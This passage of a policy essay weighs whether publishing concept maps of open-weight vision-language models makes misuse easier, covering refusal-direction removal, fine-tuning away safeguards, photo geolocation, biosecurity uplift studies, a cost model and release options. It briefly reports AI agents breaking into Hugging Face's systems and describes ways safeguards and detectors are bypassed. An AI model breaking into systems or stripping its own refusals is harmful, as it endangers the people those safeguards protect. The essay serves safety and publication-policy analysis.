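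Refusing less also has benefits. The closed models that refused all the risky tasks also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Saebo and colleagues write that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, leading closed models would not help with important defensive work, so the company used open-weight models instead.

Refusals matter more for other subjects and other models. In Halloran's experiments, the Llama model helped with nearly every cyberattack request but refused nearly all of a broader set of harmful requests until Halloran removed its refusal direction.

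SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a case in which refusals concealed a real ability. The biosecurity organisation tested two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, on getting past the safety checks that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The version with safeguards refused. A version without learned refusals or filters set a new high score, although its method would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out. OpenAI supplied that version for testing, so the result doesn't show that direction removal would work equally well.

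Even strong safeguards let some high-risk requests through. After the model's limited release, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused over 90% of the high-risk requests. These figures include the effect of company filters.

D'Incà and colleagues also found that open VLMs refuse far fewer harmful requests when the wording sounds harmless. Someone who can get an answer by rewording a request has little reason to alter the model.

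### Finding people from photographs

Some forms of misuse require image understanding. A VLM can estimate where someone took a photograph from clues such as buildings, plants and road signs. This helps with disaster response and sorting archives, but it can also help a stalker find someone.

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 25 VLMs on four collections of photographs. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images that resembled social-media posts, which are the photographs a stalker is most likely to have.

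A fair measure of marginal risk would compare a model with people who have no special training. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study that made this comparison using 50 private selfies from the internet. OpenAI's o3, a closed model, was far more accurate than non-experts at identifying where the selfies were taken. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a VLM can let ordinary users do something that would otherwise take practice.

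In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined whether open VLMs reveal less about where a photograph was taken when it looks private. Human annotators had decided how much location detail a model should give for each image. A model could name the exact place for a famous landmark, but for a private home it should name no more than a broad region or decline to answer. The table shows how often four unmodified models gave too much or too little detail on the 243 test images. It excludes responses that did not fit any of the annotators' levels.

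| Model | Too much detail | Too little detail |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 40.8% |

All four models often gave too much detail without any tampering. The scores measure how specific an answer was, not whether it was correct, so a confident guess at the wrong address also counts as too much detail. The scores therefore don't show that the models can find people reliably.

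In the same study, Chen and colleagues also used answers at different levels of detail to compute one direction that makes answers vaguer and another that makes them more specific. Their system applies the first to private scenes and the second to public ones. On Qwen3.5-4B, the system reduced the share of answers with too much detail from 43.6% to 30.7%. The second direction is dual-use because someone with the weights could apply it to private scenes instead. This might make a model state a guess it would otherwise have left out, but steering cannot give it knowledge of a place it doesn't recognise.

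The model learns this ability from its training images, and users can often access it just by asking, so refusals are a minor obstacle to this kind of misuse.

### Images and laboratory work

Biologists also rely on images when they judge the health of cells under a microscope or use photographs of test results to work out why an experiment failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures this kind of practical knowledge. According to SecureBio, its 322 questions cover laboratory methods with both beneficial and harmful uses and exclude overtly hazardous material.

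In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the test, higher than any of the experts who had taken it. SecureBio had previously seen only one other model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, do this. A few months after the GPT-5.5 result, SecureBio measured about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with experts is not exact because they usually answered only some of the questions.

These scores do not show how much the images contribute, because a model might do well by reading the photographs or by knowing a lot of virology from text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which require images. A text-only model can attempt only the other 107, so vision at least widens the range of problems a model can try to help with. To measure the benefit of vision, researchers would have to give the same model the same questions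 with and without the pictures, as Lee and colleagues did with questions from many academic subjects.

A test score also does not show that a novice could use the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

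Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest advantage for the AI group was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial does not rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled results from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with AI also got further through almost every procedure, and they reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps more often than the others did.

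Participants could upload images to the models. The study gave them smartphones, and the training before the trial covered the models' vision tools. Of those with access to AI, 60% uploaded images. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this could hide a benefit, because participants chose how many to upload and those having trouble may have asked for more help. The trial tested access to models that accept images, so it cannot separate the effect of vision from that of written advice.

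Other results suggest why images might have helped less than expected. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video shows a whole procedure, including how to hold and move the equipment, while a model given a photograph can only comment on what the user has already done. In the DNA assembly task, the models also frequently recommended incorrect sequences and materials, and a novice may not have noticed.

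The trial is weak evidence about the worst case today. Its models date from mid-2025, before any model had outscored every expert on the virology test, and newer ones may give better advice. The participants worked alone, and an experienced biologist might have caught the errors and asked better questions. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so participants avoided many difficulties a criminal would face. None of the models was an altered open-weight VLM, which would probably have been less capable than the closed models in the trial.

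### How far open models trail closed ones

How long that difference lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones, and that a few closed models have the strongest biology safeguards. It warns that these safeguards offer little practical security if people can freely get a highly capable open model that will help them. A company's filter may therefore block access to a new ability for only a few months.

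The four-month lag is a rough figure for capabilities in general. Open models may be further behind in reading laboratory photographs or closer in writing code. Not every user can run the strongest open models, which are much larger than the ones people usually alter. GLM-5.2, for example, is about a hundred times the size of a typical model in the 10a Labs census, and someone with a laptop has to use a smaller, less capable model.

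## Whether publishing concept maps lowers the cost of misuse

Researchers publish concept maps so that others can study and steer a model, but anyone with the model's weights can use the same maps. A published map could make it easier for someone who wants harmful help to stop the model from refusing. How much easier depends on what that person could already do without the map.

### The argument that it does

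The argument has five premises:

1. The map reveals a usable direction, meaning one whose removal makes the VLM answer harmful requests.
2. Finding such a direction without the map is costly.
3. No other way of getting harmful answers is as cheap as using the map.
4. The cost of the alternatives holds some people back.
5. A model that no longer refuses can help those people do serious harm.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If an easier alternative exists, people who want harmful answers will use it whether or not anyone publishes a map. If the effort required was not stopping anyone, the map only saves time for people who would have altered the model anyway. The premises can also hold for some models and not others.

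### Whether a map reveals a usable direction

None of the VLM maps described earlier includes a labeled direction that the map's makers have tested for controlling safety refusals. Most entries represent objects, and DACO's "undesirable" entries represent dangerous content.

A sparse autoencoder may still contain refusal directions that nobody has labelled. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues used autoencoders that others had published for text models to look for directions that were active more often when a model refused a harmful request than when it answered a harmless one. Strengthening a group of these directions affected refusals in much the same way as strengthening an ordinary refusal direction.

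However, the search needed examples of refused and answered requests, and those examples are enough to compute a refusal direction without a map. It also needed an autoencoder trained on the exact model. The researchers found none for their Qwen model, so they left that model out of this part of the study. A map of one version of a VLM may likewise be of little use once people have moved to the next version.

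A concept map saves an attacker work mainly if its makers have already found the refusal directions and labelled them correctly. This is possible, but the published VLM maps don't include correctly labelled refusal directions.

### Whether finding the direction unaided is costly

Most text models take little effort to misuse. Joad and colleagues computed each of their directions from a few dozen requests that called for refusal and the same number of harmless ones. People who lack the skill to do this can use a free program that automates it.

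Effective directions may be harder to find in VLMs. Lee, Shu and Xiong had little success with requests that combine text and images until they chose a direction based on its effect on the model's answers, which takes more experimentation.

But a map's labels may not help much in these difficult cases, because they describe what a direction detects, not what it controls. Someone with a map would still have to test its directions one by one. The map could shorten the search by giving them a list of candidates, but no study has measured by how much.

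### Whether other routes are as cheap

Someone who wants harmful answers can also download a copy that another person has altered, fine-tune the model, reword the request, or switch to a model that doesn't refuse it. The saving from a map is the cost of the cheapest route without it minus the cost of the cheapest route with it:

saving = C₀ − C₁

Here *C₀* is the lowest cost of misuse without the map, *C₁* is the lowest cost with it, and *m* is the cost of using the map. The map adds a route and leaves the others available, so *C₁* is the smaller of *C₀* and *m*. Publishing the map therefore lowers the cost only if *m* is below *C₀*.

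The table works through two cases with invented figures for the effort involved, which could be measured in hours. One case is a popular model with only ordinary safety training, and the other is a new model that its developer has hardened against direction removal.

| | Popular model | New hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Download an altered copy | 1 | none exists |
| Find the direction unaided | 10 | 200 |
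| Fine-tune the model | 30 | 30 |
| Use the map | 4 | 4 |
| Cheapest route without the map | 1 | 30 |
| Cheapest route with the map | 1 | 4 |
| Saving | 0 | 26 |

For the popular model, publishing the map doesn't make misuse any easier. Using the map takes less effort than finding the direction, but downloading an altered copy takes even less. The map would still save no effort if the direction were much harder to find, because downloading would remain the easiest option.

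For the hardened model, publishing the map saves an attacker 26, because misuse costs 4 with the map and 30 by fine-tuning. Finding the direction without the map would cost 200, but an attacker could fine-tune instead, so making the direction harder to find would not increase the saving.

These figures assume that the map works. Suppose instead that it contains a usable direction with probability *p*, and that someone who tries it and fails has to fine-tune the model after all. Their expected cost is then

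4 + (1 − p) × 30

If the map has an even chance of working, the expected total for trying it first is 19, and the expected saving falls from 26 to 11. If the chance is below about 13%, the expected total is higher than for fine-tuning straight away. Labels often fail to predict how a direction changes a model's answers, so the chance of success matters as much as the resources needed to try the map.

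The routes may also produce models of different quality. Fine-tuning damaged Halloran's text models more than direction removal did, and someone who needs a capable model would count that extra damage as a cost. If it added 15 to the cost of fine-tuning, the total would be 45 and the saving would rise to 41. Fine-tuning a very large model could cost far more than 30, which would raise the cap, but fewer people can run such a model.

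The saving may also be temporary. Once one person alters the hardened model and publishes the result, everyone else can download it for 1 and the map saves them nothing. The map may then only make the altered copy appear sooner, by at most a week if somebody would have fine-tuned the model within a week anyway.

### An objection to counting one map at a time

Many of the easy alternatives exist because researchers published them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to prevent misuse. They use "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that an attacker would have obtained without the publication, perhaps by discovering it or learning it from other attackers. The more likely an attacker is to get the knowledge anyway, the less harm the publication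 does.

However, they reject this reasoning when a researcher uses it to excuse a risky publication on the grounds that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier papers have already disclosed most of it. They recommend asking instead which decision one would want the whole field to make.

A serious objection to the cost calculation is that it gives the effect of a single release while everyone else's behaviour stays the same, so it can't settle what the field's general rule should be. If ten teams each planned to publish a map of the same hardened model, each could correctly say that its own map adds nothing, because nine others will be available. Yet if all ten withheld their maps, the cheapest route would cost 30 instead of 4.

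The objection is weaker for models whose altered copies are already circulating. Even if the whole field withheld future maps, those copies would remain available and the lowest cost of misuse would stay at 1. The objection is strongest for new models, hardened models and kinds of model that few people yet know how to alter.

### Whether cost holds people back

Lowering the cost increases misuse only if the cost falls below what someone is willing or able to pay. In the hardened case, a person prepared to spend 20 would give up when the cheapest route costs 30 but go ahead when it costs 4. Someone prepared to spend 50 would go ahead either way.

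Shevlane and Dafoe say the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. The width of the zone depends on what the researchers publish. A scientific insight can help highly skilled people who had not quite reached it, while working code mainly helps those who couldn't have written it from the paper.

A bare list of directions seems to help few additional people misuse a model. Using one requires knowing how to change a model's activations, and most people who can do this can also compute a refusal direction. A simple program built on the map would help many more people. Publishers should therefore consider any accompanying software separately from the directions.

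The 10a Labs census found that people published many more altered models once a program automated direction removal, which is some evidence that the effort required matters. However, the census did not measure how often the altered models were misused.

### Whether the freed model can do serious harm

The harm that matters here is marginal. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models:

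- identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how
- establish how much of this risk exists without open models
- describe the existing defences
- look for evidence that open models add to the risk
- consider how easily people could defend against the addition
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They add that these six are insufficient by themselves to show an increased risk, though not necessarily wrong.

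In their own preliminary assessments, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Non-experts could already run image generators on a phone or laptop to depict a particular person, and victims had suffered clear harm.

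Neither result transfers directly to a concept map of a VLM. The models used to make sexual images generate pictures, whereas a VLM answers in text. The low rating for vulnerability searches dates from early 2024 and was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Open models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities. But the three open models in *CyberDualEval* refused almost none of the vulnerability tasks, so using a map to remove their refusals would give attackers little extra help, even if the threat has become serious.

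One threat that depends on vision is a stalker finding out where someone took a photograph. A stalker can already attempt this without a concept map by asking other people or searching for similar pictures. Unmodified VLMs also often give more location detail than they should, so their refusals are already a weak defence. A map would add risk only for photographs that the model could place but refuses to. People who avoid posting recognisable views of their home are protected whether or not the model has been altered. The main uncertainty is how future models will behave, because a stalker would have more reason to alter a model that reliably refused such requests.

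The premise that a model can cause serious harm once its refusals are removed is most plausible when the model contains dangerous information, reliably refuses to share it, and has no equally capable alternative that will. Few current open VLMs clearly meet all three conditions.

### Where a map could still matter

The second case in the table is a hardened model, which resists ordinary direction removal. An attacker would need a map of the hardened model itself, because hardening can change where the refusal signal lies. Publishing such a map is riskiest for developers who rely on decoy directions. However, fine-tuning works against most of the defences tested so far, so a map saves an attacker only limited effort.

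**Unfamiliar architectures.** Nearly all the studies of refusal described so far used transformers, the architecture (internal design) behind most current language models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) presents a way to read a refusal direction in one model and reconstruct it in another with a different architecture. Its ethics statement acknowledges that an attacker would need the same part of the model that a defender must find to steer refusal.

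The researchers describe the added risk as "real but narrower than it first appears". Their method requires access to a model's internals, so it can't be used on models that people can reach only through a company's service. Someone who has open weights and wants to distribute a version without safeguards does have that access, and the researchers think their work would help that person find where to intervene faster. They think it would help attackers mainly with newer architectures, because effective methods for removing safeguards already exist for transformers.

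Someone who wants to misuse a transformer already has easy alternatives to a newly published method of removing concept directions. On an unfamiliar design, that method may be the easiest way to remove them. Fine-tuning still sets an upper limit on the effort misuse takes, because it doesn't require anyone to find a direction.

Bosco and Srinivasan published their method mainly to provide a working defence for these same architectures, and they could not explain the defence without revealing how they had found the relevant part of the model. They reported harmful answers only as overall rates and released no new jailbreaks. They did disclose that a widely known jailbreak completely evades their detector on one model, because they judged that knowing about a failure helps defenders more than a defence with hidden weaknesses.

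These precautions limit what a reader can copy, but they don't remove the dual-use risk. A person with the weights can still try removing a direction that was released for detecting harmful requests.

One direction can be enough to stop a model from refusing, so a concept map is more useful to someone who wants to change something specific and leave the rest of the model alone. For example, a government could distribute a VLM that describes photographs normally but never mentions a banned symbol. Users would have trouble noticing the omission because the model would seem to work well on everything else.

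Joad and colleagues found that the choice of refusal direction affects how a model words its refusals. A distributor might therefore make a model seem not to understand a question instead of openly declining it. But those directions increase refusals of every type, so a distributor who wanted to censor one topic would also need a reliable way to apply the change only to that topic.

Fine-tuning can also produce selective behaviour, given enough suitable examples. A map then spares someone the work of writing those examples and repairing any side effects. This kind of misuse has received less attention than refusal removal, although it is closer to what the existing VLM maps can be used for.

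If a direction found in one model works in others after some adjustment, a single published map could make many models easier to misuse. But Bosco and Srinivasan say in their ethics statement that their method needs contrasting examples and a separate fitting step for each architecture. Someone who has contrasting examples and the new model's weights can usually try to compute a direction in that model directly, so transfer helps mainly when the direct calculation gives a poor result.

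If people can transfer a concept direction from a public model to its successor, withholding the successor's concept map offers less protection against misuse.

### The case for publishing

Defenders need precision more than attackers do, so the features that make a concept map useful for finer control also make it useful for safety. Current VLMs often lack this precision. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) asked 18 VLMs to describe pictures of written instructions, some of them harmful. The desired response was to describe the harmless parts, such as the layout, and warn about the harmful text without adding details that would help someone act on it.

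OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano did best, but gave the desired response to only 12.9% of the harmful images. GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of them and gave the desired response to 0.2%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B refused only 7.6% but gave the desired response to 3.0%. Strengthening a single refusal direction in Qwen2.5-VL-72B would presumably make it behave more like GPT-4.1, which is not what a defender wants.

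The benchmark's standard is demanding, because a picture that contains only a dangerous question gives the reader no instructions, and many users would want a model to transcribe it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the results show why a developer may need to control separately whether a model recognises danger, warns about it and declines to help.

The DACO experiments give some evidence that a large concept map makes steering more effective and reduces the loss of fluency. According to Luo and colleagues, earlier steering methods typically used fewer than 20 concepts. On Qwen2.5-VL, one of these methods reached an MM-SafetyBench score of 0.653 with one judge, compared with 0.990 for DACO. It also lowered the fluency of the answers from 0.917 to 0.691, while DACO kept it at 0.905. The advantage was much smaller on LLaVA 1.6, where the earlier method scored 0.944 for safety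 and 0.858 for fluency, and DACO scored 0.961 and 0.880.

Publishing a map also helps outsiders audit a model. Kapoor and colleagues argue that public weights allow researchers, auditors and journalists to examine a model closely and find problems its developer missed, though they add that this doesn't guarantee anyone will do so. A map reduces the work involved. An auditor examining a VLM used to sort job applications could check whether directions for age or skin colour affect its recommendations without first training an autoencoder.

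A third use is detection. A company that hosts a VLM can watch for requests that strongly activate directions for dangerous content, but publishing those directions could help attackers avoid the company's detector. Shevlane and Dafoe give an example from Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. When Grover's developers filtered its articles with a detector, the ones that remained were harder to detect, unless the developers trained the detector on many such articles. A company might therefore use a public map for research and keep the details of its working detector private.

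### Positions in the publication debate

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it was concerned about misuse. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. Publication works well there because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically.

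Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research is less likely to favour defenders. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and a software update cannot change those habits. They tentatively conclude that publication will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases where AI research carries misuse risks. Their analysis deliberately leaves out the other benefits of science, so publication may still be worthwhile overall in those cases.

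The computer-security model fits open-weight VLMs poorly for two more reasons. Developers can't fix the copies people have downloaded, and attackers and defenders use the same vector. These points weigh against publishing a concept map only if it gives attackers something they lack. For a popular model with many altered copies, publishing does little harm and there is little need for a fix.

In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) address a different danger. They ask whether publishing mechanistic interpretability research, which studies how neural networks work internally, could speed up the development of more powerful AI more than it improves safety, and they find no general answer. They recommend publishing low-risk work widely and sharing work that could greatly increase capabilities with a few trusted people first.

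Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much caution this requires. One argued that far more people work on making AI powerful than on understanding it, so openness mainly helps those trying to understand it. Another replied that a method good enough to explain a network fully would also show people how to improve it. On this view, current interpretability methods are safe to publish mostly because they do not yet work very well.

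The comment most relevant to concept maps compared interpretability software with cars and programming libraries, which improved because many people used them, complained and made small changes. Concept maps also need many users to improve. A label such as "shooting script" is more likely to be corrected if outsiders can test it, and mistakes may last longer in a map that stays within one company. But wider use would also give attackers better labels.

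Kapoor and colleagues argue that claims about misuse need evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. They found existing research insufficient to measure this for most kinds of misuse. That lack of evidence doesn't show that open models are safe, and they acknowledge that their framework does not cover risks nobody has thought of. The framework also provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. Publishing a concept map could be well worth some added risk if it helps defenders, but not worth even a very small risk if it is useless to them.

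### Release options

Researchers can publish some parts of a project and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that they can release their results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools separately. Researchers can also put extra work into the defensive tools and publish those first.

| Option | Obstacle to misuse | Cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | None | None in access, but attackers can study defences built on the map |
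| Withheld safety labels | Attackers have to identify useful directions themselves | Defenders have to repeat the labelling and cannot check the original |
| Gated access | Attackers need approval or a leaked copy | Independent researchers and small companies may be excluded |
| Delay | Attackers must wait or use another route | Defenders lose the same time, often when a model is new |
| Advance notice to developers | The developer can harden a model before release | Other defenders wait, and the developer may do nothing |

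Publishing the full concept map helps defenders most and is easiest to justify for a popular model that people can already download without safeguards. Withholding the map would deny researchers a useful tool, while attackers could still easily use the version without safeguards.

Withholding safety labels probably provides little protection, since an attacker could have another model assign them, as Luo and colleagues did. If this labelling raised the cost of using the map from 4 to 9 in the hardened case, the saving would fall only from 26 to 21. A small company that wanted to use the map for safety would also have to repeat the labelling, and outside researchers could not check the original labels for errors.

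Leaving out only the directions that researchers have shown to control refusal might work better, since finding these takes experiments, not just labels. The rest of the map would still be useful for studying objects or bias. But defenders working on refusal would lose the part they need most, and someone with the weights could still search for the missing directions.

**Gated access** gives the full map only to researchers whom the project has approved. The developers of Grover did something similar, letting researchers request the larger model by email for several months before releasing it to everyone. Such restrictions are hard to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as evidence, and a file of directions is no harder to pass on than a model. Gating may still slow down people with little skill and few contacts. It also requires someone to judge applications,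 and a university researcher would probably get approval more easily than an unaffiliated volunteer or a small company in another country.

Delaying publication helps if something useful happens in the meantime, such as the developer finishing a safer version or defenders building tools around the map. For a new hardened model, the map saves attackers work only until an altered copy becomes available by another route. A project could therefore wait until that happens and then publish at little extra risk. If no copy appears, the delay could go on indefinitely, and defenders would have no map for the model whose safeguards have held up best. A review date would at least stop the delay from becoming permanent by default.

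Advance notice to developers is most useful before they release the weights. A team that finds a refusal direction in a test version can tell the developer, who can then harden the model, repeat the safety tests or postpone the release. After release, notice can improve only later versions. The team should agree on a publication date with the developer at the start, because a developer that can't recall its weights may prefer to keep the weakness secret.

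A project can also combine these options. For a new VLM with an unfamiliar architecture, it might notify the developer, share the refusal directions with a few independent testers, and publish the object directions immediately. The restrictions would slow and inconvenience defenders, so they make sense only while the map would still be the easiest route to misuse.
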